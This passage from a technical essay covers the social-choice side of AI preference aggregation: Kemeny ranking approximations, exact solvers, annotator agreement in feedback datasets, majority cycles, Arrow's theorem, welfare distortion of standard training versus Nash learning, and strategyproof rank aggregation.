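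This guarantee is much weaker than a ratio of 2 on disagreement. A random order also respects half the weight on average, and so does the better of any order and its reverse. Maximising agreement and minimising disagreement have the same exact solution, but the two kinds of approximation differ. Suppose annotators make 10,000 judgments. The table gives the number of contradictions that each guarantee allows when the best ranking has 100 or 4,500:

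| Guarantee | Best ranking contradicts 100 | Best ranking contradicts 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the best agreement | 5,050 | 7,250 |
| At most twice the lowest disagreement | 200 | 9,000 |
| At least 99% of the best agreement | 199 | 4,555 |
| At most 1% above the lowest disagreement | 101 | 4,545 |

An approximation factor on disagreement is valuable when annotators mostly agree, but even a small factor can be useless when they are deeply divided. In the MultiPref dataset, the majority's share averages 63%, so any fixed choice contradicts at least 37% of the judgments. In a ranking problem with this much disagreement, a ratio of 2 would allow 74% contradictions and 11/7 would allow 58%, both worse than the 50% of a random order. A ratio of 4/3 would allow 49%. The algorithms would do better than these limits. Copying a random annotator would contradict at most 47% of the judgments,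 by the formula 2w(1 − w).

Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra's theorem also covers this version, so on general graphs, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best agreement greater than one half is now known to be NP-hard. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme shows that this limit doesn't apply when every pair has been compared.

Cohen and colleagues also improve the greedy method by first dividing the items into groups. Two items belong to the same group if a path of majority arrows leads from each to the other. The arrows between groups never form a cycle, so every optimal order follows them, and the greedy method only has to order the items within each group. They tested this on 10,000 random preference tables for each size from three to nine items, and the results were within about 5% of the optimum. However, the test did not use real preferences, and because it measured agreement,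 the gap in disagreement could be larger.

### Nearly the same cost, a different result

A ranking whose total disagreement with the annotators is within 1% of the minimum may still differ from the Kemeny ranking where it matters most. Suppose the nine annotators who ranked the three essay responses also rank 24 others, and all nine place these below the original three. Five annotators rank the 24 in one order, starting with x, and the other four rank them in the reverse order.

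The Kemeny ranking starts a, b, c and then follows the five annotators. It contradicts 10 judgments about the essay responses and four on each of the 276 pairs among the others, for a total of 1,114. A ranking that starts b, c, x, a and is otherwise the same contradicts 12 judgments about the essay responses, and it contradicts all nine annotators by placing x above a. Its total is 1,125, which is 0.99% above the minimum, but it has a different winner and violates Pareto optimality, which Kemeny's rule always satisfies.

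Restoring Pareto optimality takes little computation. Whenever a ranking puts response x above response a although every annotator prefers a, swapping the two reduces the total number of disagreements between the ranking and the annotators. The swap removes one disagreement per annotator on the pair itself. For any response c ranked between x and a, an annotator who places c above both or below both disagrees with the new order as often as with the old one, and an annotator who places c between a and x disagrees with it less often. After at most one swap per pair of responses, the ranking no longer reverses any unanimous preference.

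One can restore pairwise majority consistency by arranging Cohen and colleagues' groups in the order of the majority arrows and keeping the existing order inside each group. This never raises the cost if there are no tied pairs. When the majorities contain no cycle, every group has one member and the result is the majority ranking. The same step puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. One can restore Kemeny's condition on neighbours by swapping adjacent candidates whenever the lower one beats the upper one by majority. Each swap lowers the cost, so the swapping also ends after a polynomial number of steps.

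Some fast algorithms need less repair. Copying one annotator's ranking respects every unanimous preference but can violate pairwise majority consistency. KwikSort satisfies both axioms if the number of annotators is odd and everyone ranks all the candidates. KwikSort puts b above a pivot and a below it only if one majority prefers b to the pivot and another prefers the pivot to a. The two majorities share at least one annotator, who must prefer b to a, so KwikSort can't reverse a unanimous preference for a over b.

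In the example with 27 responses, these repairs give a ranking that starts b, c, a, x and contradicts 1,116 judgments. It satisfies both axioms and the condition on neighbours, but b still comes first. No quick repair can correct the winner in general, because deciding whether a candidate is a Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. The repaired ranking describes the annotators' opinions almost as well as the Kemeny ranking, since it contradicts just two more of their 3,159 judgments. But if the developer had committed to Kemeny's rule, the system would favour the wrong response.

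No repair can make a fast rule satisfy all of Young and Levenglick's conditions unless P = NP. The Borda rule does not satisfy the condition on neighbours. A fast rule that satisfies that condition and treats everyone equally will sometimes produce the same ranking for two groups of annotators but a different ranking when the groups are combined.

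## How hard are the cases that real preference data produce?

A developer needs a fast approximation only if the exact ranking would take too long to compute. For the handful of responses that annotators usually compare, a laptop can find the exact Kemeny ranking in a fraction of a second. The problem becomes hard again when a developer wants to rank hundreds of options, or when one reward model has to fit the judgments on many prompts at once.

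### How many responses annotators compare

Most prompts in current preference datasets have very few responses. Of the four datasets on which Halpern and colleagues trained their groups of reward models, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have about two compared pairs per prompt. The majority preferences on two pairs can't form a cycle, so some ranking agrees with both. That ranking is a Kemeny ranking, and the developer only has to count votes to find it. PersonalLLM has 28 pairs per prompt, covering every pair among eight responses.

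Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear rewards using statement rankings from 2,710 groups of five people. Each group's four statements have 24 possible orders, so a computer could find every group's Kemeny ranking by checking 65,040 orders in total. In the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, a labeler ranked at most nine responses, which have 362,880 possible orders.

Beyond about ten responses, trying every order becomes slow, but *dynamic programming* avoids most of the work. It finds the best order of every small set of responses and uses these results for larger sets. If response x comes last in a set S, the cost of the best such order is

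lowest cost for S without x + number of judgments that prefer x to another member of S.

The algorithm tries each member of S as x and keeps the result that contradicts the fewest judgments. For the nine annotators who ranked the essay responses, the best order of a and b contradicts 3 judgments, the best order of b and c contradicts 2, and the best order of a and c contradicts 4. Putting c last also contradicts the five judgments that prefer c to a and the two that prefer c to b, for a total of 3 + 7 = 10. Putting a last gives 2 + 10 = 12, and putting b last gives 4 + 10 = 14. The minimum is 10, which is the total for the Kemeny ranking a, b, c.

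The saving comes from the fact that there are far fewer sets than orders:

| Responses | Possible rankings | Steps with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 2,304 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 10.5 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 16 billion |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10^47 | 22 trillion |

The method can process twenty responses in seconds. But the computer has to store about a billion intermediate results for thirty responses and about a trillion for forty, so it soon runs out of memory.

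### Exact methods for longer lists

For longer lists, the standard exact method is an integer program. It has the same variables and triangle conditions as the linear program for approximate rankings, but each x(a, b) must be 0 or 1, so every solution is a ranking. A solver starts with the linear program, which allows fractions. If the solution gives some pair a fractional value, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a above b and one with b above a. The linear program gives a lower bound on the objective value in each case, and the solver discards a case when this bound is no better than the best ranking found so far. When no cases remain, the best ranking found is provably optimal.

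The program has about 4.6 million triangle conditions with 240 candidates and about 332 million with a thousand, so researchers look for rules that settle as many pairs as possible in advance.

One such rule splits the candidates into blocks, much like Cohen and colleagues' groups, so that the solver can rank each block separately.

Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, add a rule for single pairs. Suppose most annotators prefer a to b, but a ranking puts b above a with other responses in between. Moving a up to just above b, or b down to just below a, would correct this. If the margin of a over b outweighs the possible losses from these moves, at least one of them always improves the ranking, so no Kemeny ranking has b above a.

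This rule solves the essay example without trying any rankings. The margin of a over b is 3. In the ranking b, c, a, moving a to the top gains 3 and loses only the margin of c over a, which is 1, so a must be above b. The margin of b over c is 5. In the ranking c, a, b, moving c to the bottom gains 5 and again loses only 1, so b must be above c. The ranking is therefore a, b, c, which puts a above c even though the majority prefers c to a.

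In general, several responses may come between a and b, and the rule compares the margin with a weighted average of the losses from the two moves, using whichever weights work best. A 2020 version weighted the moves equally and would have left the order of a and b undecided, because the average loss, (1 + 5)/2 = 3, is at least as large as the margin.

Phung and Hamel illustrate the combined effect with an example of four voters and eight candidates. The majorities alone separate only one candidate from the other seven. Adding the rule for pairs splits the candidates into blocks of four, two, one and one. This leaves 24 orders of the block of four and two orders of the block of two to check, instead of 40,320 orders of all eight candidates.

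### When agreement speeds up the search

Some exact algorithms are slow only when the annotators' majorities conflict a lot. Suppose there are no ties and the Kemeny ranking reverses majority arrows with a total weight of k. The ranking must reverse at least one arrow in every cycle of three, so an algorithm can pick any such cycle, try reversing each of its three arrows separately, and continue from each result. No branch needs to reverse a total weight of more than k, and every arrow weighs at least 1, so at most 3^k branches are enough. If k isn't known in advance, the algorithm can try 1, 2, 3 and so on. Even with a thousand candidates, there are at most 243 branches for k = 5 and about 3.5 billion for k = 20.

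Agreement among annotators can also make the problem smaller. A response that more than half of the annotators rank first beats every other response, so it comes first in every Kemeny ranking and the algorithm only has to rank the others. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) applies a similar rule to responses at either end of the ranking.

Betzler and colleagues found a rule that also works in the middle of the ranking. If at least three quarters of the annotators agree on every comparison that involves a particular response, every Kemeny ranking follows the majority on all those comparisons. This rule can still help when annotators are divided about the remaining responses, whereas the earlier guarantee requires more than two thirds agreement on every pair. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) strengthens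 the three-quarters rule.

### Results on benchmarks

Exact solvers can handle lists far longer than any slate of responses in current feedback data. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) compares fast heuristics on 83 problems for which an exact procedure proved the optimum within 600 seconds. Most are simulated, with 20 to 90 items, but they also include real rankings of 229 universities and 240 cities. The gap in the table is the shortfall on a correlation scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a ranking agrees with the voters':

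| Method | Optimal results out of 83 | Average gap | Largest gap | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 72 | 0.000007 | 0.00008 | 12.7 seconds |
| BioConsert | 66 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 193 seconds |
| KwikSort, allowing ties | 17 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 3.6 seconds |
| KwikSort | 4 | 0.063 | 0.90 | 3.0 seconds |

For rankings without ties, a gap of 0.0001 would mean contradicting an extra 0.005% of the judgments. The best heuristics come much closer to the optimum than any proven approximation ratio guarantees. KwikSort probably did poorly because the task allows ties in the final ranking, while the ordinary version of KwikSort always produces a strict order.

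The benchmark contains only problems that the exact procedure solved, so these figures may overstate its performance and can't show how often it would run out of time. People may also disagree less about the universities, cities and similar items in the real problems than about a contested political answer.

Phung and Hamel report that their reductions help solve problems with up to a thousand candidates. They warn that commercial solvers use rounded arithmetic and often return slightly suboptimal results on difficult problems. Their rule can be run using only whole numbers, which would matter to an auditor who wants proof that a ranking is optimal.

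For even larger problems, Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, accept an order for some pairs that they can't prove correct. They use these pairs to cut the list into blocks, solve each block of manageable size exactly and join the results. Many of the resulting rankings were optimal. One test used 100 simulated elections with 50 candidates, drawn from the Mallows model. In that model, every voter reports a noisy version of the same ranking, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on a population with several opposed camps.

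### How much annotators agree

Annotators disagree enough in real feedback data that a developer can't rely on the two-thirds guarantee. The next table gives the average share of annotators who chose the majority's option in the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used. The last column gives the average that would result if every annotator flipped a coin, which is above 50% because small groups often split unevenly by chance. With four annotators, coin flips give a 4–0 result one eighth of the time and a 3–1 result half of the time, so the average majority share is 69%.

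| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Average majority share | With coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | about 72% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% | 62% |

MultiPref's average is below two thirds, so some of its pairs must fall below the threshold. The other averages are above it, but some pairs in those datasets may still fall below it. For example, an average of 84% could come from a dataset in which 68% of pairs are unanimous and 32% are evenly split. PersonalLLM's figure measures agreement among reward models, which may differ from agreement among people.

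The comparison with coin flips also suggests caution about the human datasets. HelpSteer2's 74% is barely higher than chance would produce, so it is weak evidence of agreement. MultiPref's 63% is below the average that independent either-or votes would produce even if every annotator chose at random. The figure may count ties as half a vote for each side, or the dataset may contain a disproportionate number of disputed pairs. Only the Reddit summaries, with more than seven annotators per pair, show clear agreement among people.

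A ranking problem can be easy even when agreement on a pair falls below the threshold. With two responses, a majority of 51% determines the ranking. With eight, a computer can find the best order even if every pair splits almost evenly. Low agreement affects computing time only when the list is too long for dynamic programming.

### Do cycles become unavoidable?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that majority cycles are almost certain once there are many responses. They prove that with n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

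1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. They conclude that reward models are very unlikely to capture human preferences accurately.

The theorem depends on how annotators form their rankings. In the simplest version, called *impartial culture*, each annotator draws a ranking at random from all possible rankings. The more general version uses the *Luce model*, in which each response x has a weight λ(x) between two fixed bounds. Each annotator picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

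A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows, which can be shown by splitting the responses into separate groups of three. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (one in eighteen) produce a cycle. Under impartial culture, the rankings within separate groups are independent, so for n responses, where n is a multiple of three, the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine responses, 85% for 99 and 99.7% for 300.

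Under the Luce model, however, these cycles come from having few annotators. The probability that an annotator prefers x to y is λ(x) / (λ(x) + λ(y)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with r(x) = log λ(x). The whole population's preferences therefore have the form that standard reward models assume, and its majorities contain no cycle if the weights λ differ. A small panel can still produce a cycle by chance. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators form a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time.

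In this model, a reward model that fails to match the panel's majorities may still describe the population correctly. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking of three people's votes wouldn't help much, because so few votes are a poor estimate of what the population thinks. When the population splits 60–40 on a pair, the majority of a three-person panel prefers the less popular option 35% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101.

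Under impartial culture, by contrast, adding annotators doesn't make the cycles disappear. But in that model the population is evenly split on every pair of responses, so no response has more support than any other.

Whether one response beats all the others matters more than whether there is a cycle among poor responses. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the Luce model with three annotators, the probability of such a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. The probability still tends to zero if some annotators rank the responses arbitrarily, as long as more than half follow the model. This is again because many responses within a fixed range of weights include many close competitors, which a small panel can't tell apart.

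Real preferences don't fit impartial culture, the model in which everyone ranks at random. In the data on groups of five, the error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that about a quarter of the majority preferences are unanimous, excluding those their method drops to break cycles. Five people who ranked at random would be unanimous on one pair in sixteen. Five people drawn from a population that splits 75–25 on every pair would be unanimous 24% of the time, which is close to the implied share.

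Neither assumption covers cycles like the one in the essay example, where groups of annotators hold systematically different rankings and a larger sample would produce the same cycle. Researchers have to measure how common such cycles are.

### What researchers have counted

No study appears to have measured how often majorities of human annotators form cycles in AI feedback data. The groups of five would suit such a count because everyone ranked all four statements and an odd number of people can't tie. Nasipuri and colleagues remove any cycles before fitting a reward but don't report how many there were.

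The closest figure from human votes comes from *BallotRank* (2026), which examines 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked voting. It finds that 73.62% have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head-to-head. The other 26% include ties for the lead as well as cycles, and ties are common in small polls. A poll with a winner can also contain a cycle among the losing options. The figure shows that a clear majority winner is common when people vote on questions of their own choosing, but AI feedback may be different.

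Studies in which the "voters" are not people find higher rates of cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranks language models by measures such as accuracy, running time and output length on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. A subject counts if any three of the six measures produce a cycle among any three models. Accuracy and speed also conflict for technical reasons that have no parallel among annotators.

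*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds sets of cyclic examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. For example, response a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on honesty. Each set contains 216 to 363 examples. The sets can be used to test whether a preference model can represent cycles, but they don't show how often cycles occur, because the researchers chose the criterion for each comparison to create a cycle.

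Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. The estimate assumes every division is equally likely, so it is a benchmark and not a measurement of real feedback. Even if cycles were about as common in real feedback, a developer could still find the exact Kemeny ranking for each small set of responses.

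### Where small slates stop helping

A short list of responses is easier to rank partly because it leaves options out. On a contested value question, four responses may cover only some of the positions people hold. If a developer collects 100 statements to cover more of them, many may have similar levels of support, and the rules for settling pairs in advance will then decide fewer comparisons. The benchmarks cover lists of about this size, but they don't show that a solver would succeed when annotators are deeply divided. The ranking would also be sensitive to who took part, so on a fixed budget, adding annotators may improve it more than using a better solver.

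Choosing a proportional set of principles is a different problem from ranking them, so good results on Kemeny benchmarks don't show that an exact selection from a pool of 100 would be fast.

Pooling data over prompts can also turn many easy problems into a hard one. Nasipuri and colleagues pooled 2,000 statements. If each statement could have its own score, the problem would split into 500 separate parts with 24 possible orders each, or 12,000 orders in all. But the statements share one linear reward, so the parts can't be solved separately, and Nasipuri and colleagues had to replace the exact integer program with a linear program.

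The number of features affected their results more than the choice of method did:

| Features | Majorities reversed by the linear program | Majorities reversed by linear Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% |

With 768 features, the linear program reversed 1.4% of majorities, so an exact solution could improve on it by at most 1.4 percentage points. With 150 features, it reversed 23.5%, and the possible improvement is anywhere from zero to 23.5 points because nobody knows the true minimum. There, it reversed fewer majorities overall than Bradley-Terry, but more of the unanimous preferences (9.3% compared with 8.3%).

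All these studies measure how well a ranking or reward agrees with recorded judgments. No study has measured how much harm inexact aggregation causes in a deployed model. To measure it, researchers could take prompts with complete rankings of several responses, compute both the exact Kemeny rankings and the rankings a fast method produces, train one model on each, and ask new annotators to compare the models' answers. For slates of up to nine responses, computing the exact rankings would be a negligible part of the experiment's cost.

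## Which limits would remain with unlimited computing power?

None of the NP-hardness results would matter if a machine could instantly solve any problem in NP. A developer could use it to find the exact Kemeny ranking of a thousand responses, an exactly calibrated group of rankings, or the best list of principles under Monroe's rule. An auditor could use it to check a published Kemeny ranking by testing whether a better one exists.

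Other problems would remain. Reasonable requirements can contradict one another, comparisons leave out how much people care, and annotators may not answer honestly.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result in social choice theory. It concerns rules that turn a profile into one collective ranking, and it asks for four things:

- The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
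- The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, so it contains no cycles.
- The rule satisfies Pareto optimality.
- The order of a and b in the result depends only on how each annotator orders a and b, and not on where anyone puts c. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, only dictatorships meet all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one annotator's preferences always prevail.

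The rankings from the nine annotators of the essay responses show where the conditions clash. Four rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. A group is *decisive* if the result follows its members on any pair on which they all agree. If the seven annotators who prefer b to c are decisive, the result puts b above c. It must also rank a against c. If it puts a above c, the four annotators who rank a, b, c prevail on that pair against the other five. Otherwise, c is at least level with a, and since b is above c, b is also above a. The three who rank b, c, a then prevail on a and b against the other six.

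Either way, some of the seven have got their ranking of one pair when everyone else disagreed, and independence implies that they get it whenever people split the same way on that pair. They can then decide other pairs too. Suppose the four always get a above c when the rest disagree. Let them rank a, c, b in that order, while everyone else puts c above both a and b. The result has a above c, and Pareto optimality puts c above b, so a is above b however the others order those two. Repeating this step covers every pair, so the four are a decisive group.

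So a decisive group of seven contains a smaller decisive group, and the same argument applies to any decisive group of two or more. Pareto optimality makes the full group of annotators decisive, so repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive annotator.

More computing power would not remove this limit, because the theorem holds even for two annotators ranking three candidates, where only 36 profiles are possible.

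According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is that a rule has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. Standard training weakens independence, which is why adding response c moved b ahead of a in the painkiller example. Kemeny's rule also gives up independence. It ranks the essay responses a, b, c, but if b were removed, c would beat a by five votes to four. Nash learning returns a lottery instead of a ranking, but the chance of choosing a over b still depends on whether c is available.

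A developer could also drop the requirement that the rule work for every profile. If opinions lie along a single line and the number of annotators is odd, majority preferences never form a cycle, and following them satisfies the other conditions. However, opinions on contested questions often don't lie along a single line.

### Equal shares, unequal welfare

Arrow's theorem assumes that annotators only rank the responses. If they could report on a common scale how much they value each response, the developer could add up these utilities and rank the responses by the total. The order of any two responses would then depend only on what people think of those two.

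The classic argument for adding up individual utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society's preferences treat people symmetrically and are indifferent between two gambles when every person is. The sum of individual utilities is then the only measure of social welfare that fits these assumptions. The theorem provides no way to put two people's utilities on the same scale, which is a serious gap.

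In any case, developers mostly have comparisons, and these can hide large differences in welfare. Suppose response a mentions a dangerous drug interaction and response b leaves it out. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each annotator chooses a with probability

σ(η × (utility of a − utility of b)),

where η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. With η = 5, the following population splits evenly:

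| Group | Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the other drug | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Don't take it | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 | 50% |

Now imagine another population with a and b exchanged, so that a fifth of people badly need the shorter response and the rest slightly prefer the warning. Its answers also split 50–50, but b is worth two and a half times as much as a on average. A developer who sees only the even split can't tell which population gave the answers.

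The cause is the shape of the curve σ. A utility gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%. Strong preferences therefore count for too little. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any formula in which the probability isn't a linear function of the gap.

### How much welfare can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as *distortion*. This is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility they could have had.

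In classical voting theory, where people always vote for what they prefer, the Borda rule has infinite distortion. Noisy answers lessen this problem. People who care little about a choice answer less consistently than people who care a lot, so the share of answers favoring each option partly reflects how strongly people feel.

Some distortion is still unavoidable. If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

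D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

even with infinitely many annotators. D is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. The proof extends the drug example to a long list of responses. A minority values one special response at 1, the majority places a small value on all the others, and every pair splits 50–50. The data contain no clue about which response is special, so with a hundred responses a method can do no better than a 1% chance of finding it.

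Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, and the proof is short. Write U for average utility, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, the average slope of the choice curve between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. The steepest slope is ¼. Bounding the curve with these two slopes gives, for any responses x and y,

share preferring x to y − ½ ≤ η × (¼ × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)).

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So if x comes from the Nash policy and y from the best one, the left side averages at least zero. This means U(best)/U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

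The linear program for Nash learning therefore already gives the best possible guarantee, and the imagined machine could not improve on it.

Standard training has weaker guarantees, especially when the developer limits how far the model may drift from its original version. The approximations in the table are for large η:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
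| Any method, one comparison per annotator | At least D, about η/2 | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard training | Between η and D², about η²/4 | Can grow exponentially with η |

An example with η = 10 shows how the exponential loss arises. One person in 5,000 values response b at 1 and the other responses at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. On average, a is worth 0.1 and b is worth 0.0002. Both almost always lose to c, but b wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a only 2.2, because a few people strongly prefer b. If comparisons with c outnumber direct comparisons of a and b by 100,000 to one, the reward model scores b above a. If the original language model also almost never writes c, and the limit on drift keeps c rare, tuning leads the model to produce b instead of a. Users then get a five-hundredth of the value that a would have given them.

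### Is standard training a decent utilitarian?

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the original model tends to write. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one it answers. In the example, c dominates the data, but the original model rarely produces it. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the model's output. In a representative range of limits on drift, Oko and colleagues find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to ηB. If the two distributions match, it grows in proportion to η, which is the best possible order. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

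The two analyses are compatible because they make different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues let the data and the original model differ in any way, and they explicitly left open how standard training performs when the data and model match. Oko and colleagues answer that question, but for a modified algorithm that clips extreme values of the fitted rewards before tuning starts. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) add in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the result for matching distributions assumes the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. That result also gives only the order of growth, whereas Nash learning's factor is exact.

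The right analysis for a developer depends mostly on where its data come from. A developer that collects comparisons between its own model's responses is close to the matching case, but one that reuses a public dataset of other models' responses may not be.

The size of the losses in practice is harder to judge. If people choose the better response 99% of the time when the difference in value is as large as possible, then η is about 4.6 and D about 2.3. Nash learning would then achieve at least 43% of the best possible average.

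Brodkey and colleagues measured actual losses using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and looked at six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. In the group that did worst, the distortion of Nash learning averaged 1.28. Serving a coffee uniformly at random did better, at 1.12, because Nash learning had raised the overall average at the expense of some groups. A new method that uses each person's group memberships, and can serve different people different coffees, reduced the figure to 1.08. The simulated annotators always chose the coffee they had rated higher. In that case D is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, so the worst case looks pessimistic. However, the experiment also kept every policy fairly close to a uniform choice, which limits how badly any method can do.

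### What a second comparison adds

A developer may care about how evenly benefits are spread as well as about the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first response has higher *Nash welfare*, which is the product of everyone's utilities (and is unrelated to Nash learning), because each pair of people contributes 2 × 2 rather than 3 × 1.

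One comparison per annotator isn't enough to optimize an objective that depends on how much a response divides people. Suppose one population cares only about caution, with half wanting more and half wanting less, and another cares only about length, with half wanting long responses and half wanting short ones. Any two responses that differ in both caution and length would split both populations 50–50, so these comparisons can't distinguish the populations. Yet an extremely cautious response would sharply divide the first population and leave the second indifferent.

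Asking each person two questions distinguishes the caution population from the length population. Each person first compares a cautious, long response with a bold, short one, and then a cautious, short response with a bold, long one. People in the caution population choose the cautious response both times or not at all, while people in the length population choose it exactly once.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a general version for a linear model, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features and the weights differ from person to person. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to find out how much the weights vary. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights, and so is one graded comparison with answers such as "slightly better" and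 "much better". These results need mild structural conditions.

The claim about averages is compatible with the lower bound D because Gölz and colleagues allow any pattern of utilities, while the linear model assumes that a few weights per person explain all the answers. People in the linear model also always choose the response they prefer, so they answer the same way whether they care a lot or a little. Researchers using the model therefore have to fix in advance how much each person's preferences count, which is as much a value judgment as a technical assumption.

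The second comparison helps only if the developer records which answers came from the same person. Bradley-Terry training and Nash learning both pool all the answers, and Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound D still applies to both methods however many comparisons each annotator makes. Keeping annotator identifiers takes very little effort. Halpern and colleagues list other information that is easy to collect, such as an annotator's choice of the best of three responses or the time they take to answer.

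### Annotators who misreport

So far every annotator has answered honestly. In the painkiller example, the Bradley-Terry fit puts b ahead of a, by 7 Borda points to 6. If two of the three annotators whose honest ranking is a, b, c report a, c, b instead to lower the score of a's main rival, b drops to 5 points and a comes first.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. For rules that pick a single winner, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s showed that no reasonable deterministic rule has this property. A ranking contains more information than a winner, so one might hope for more room there. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, show that there is little. They assume that annotators want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking in Kendall tau distance. With three candidates, Kemeny's rule with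 suitable tie-breaking is strategyproof. With four, it fails in this example:

- a, b, c, d
- c, d, a, b
- d, b, a, c
- b, c, d, a
- a, d, c, b

The Kemeny ranking is d, a, b, c, which disagrees on four pairs with the annotator who ranks b, c, d, a. If that annotator reports c, b, d, a instead, three rankings tie. When the tie-breaking order favours c, the result is c, d, a, b, which disagrees with the annotator's true ranking on three pairs.

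Eberl and Lederer's main theorem covers deterministic rules that treat annotators equally and satisfy Pareto optimality. No such rule is strategyproof with five or more candidates and an even number of annotators, or with four candidates and a number of annotators divisible by four. The restriction on numbers is partly necessary, because strategyproof rules of this kind exist for four candidates with three or five annotators. With five or more candidates and any odd number of annotators from three upwards, the impossibility holds if the rule must also follow any preference shared by all but one annotator.

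A computer found the core of the proof. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so two annotators can produce 120² = 14,400 profiles, and a rule assigns one of the 120 rankings to each. Eberl and Lederer wrote this as a logical formula, with a variable for each statement of the form "this profile gets this ranking". They left out rankings that violate Pareto optimality and treated profiles as the same if they differ only in who submitted which ranking. They also added a condition ruling out each pair of results that would reward a misreport. The formula has 227,880 variables and about 59 million conditions. A SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values satisfying such a formula, proved in less than a minute that no such values exist.

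The solver did the same for four candidates and four annotators, and two arguments extend these cases. If a suitable rule existed for more candidates, it could be used for fewer by adding dummy candidates at the bottom of everyone's ranking. If one existed for a multiple of the number of annotators, it could be used for the original number by copying each annotator. Eberl and Lederer also checked the whole theorem with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

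Satisfiability is NP-complete, but the large instance solved for this proof turned out to be easy. Unlimited computing power would only have produced the same negative result sooner.

The theorem covers only deterministic rules. Drawing one annotator at random and using that person's ranking is strategyproof, because a report matters only if its author is drawn, and in that case an honest report gives the author the best result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this "random dictatorship" as its main example of a strategyproof method. On average, the chosen ranking contradicts at most twice as many judgments as the best possible ranking would. But a developer would have to accept choosing at random whose opinion counts.

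### Hardness as protection

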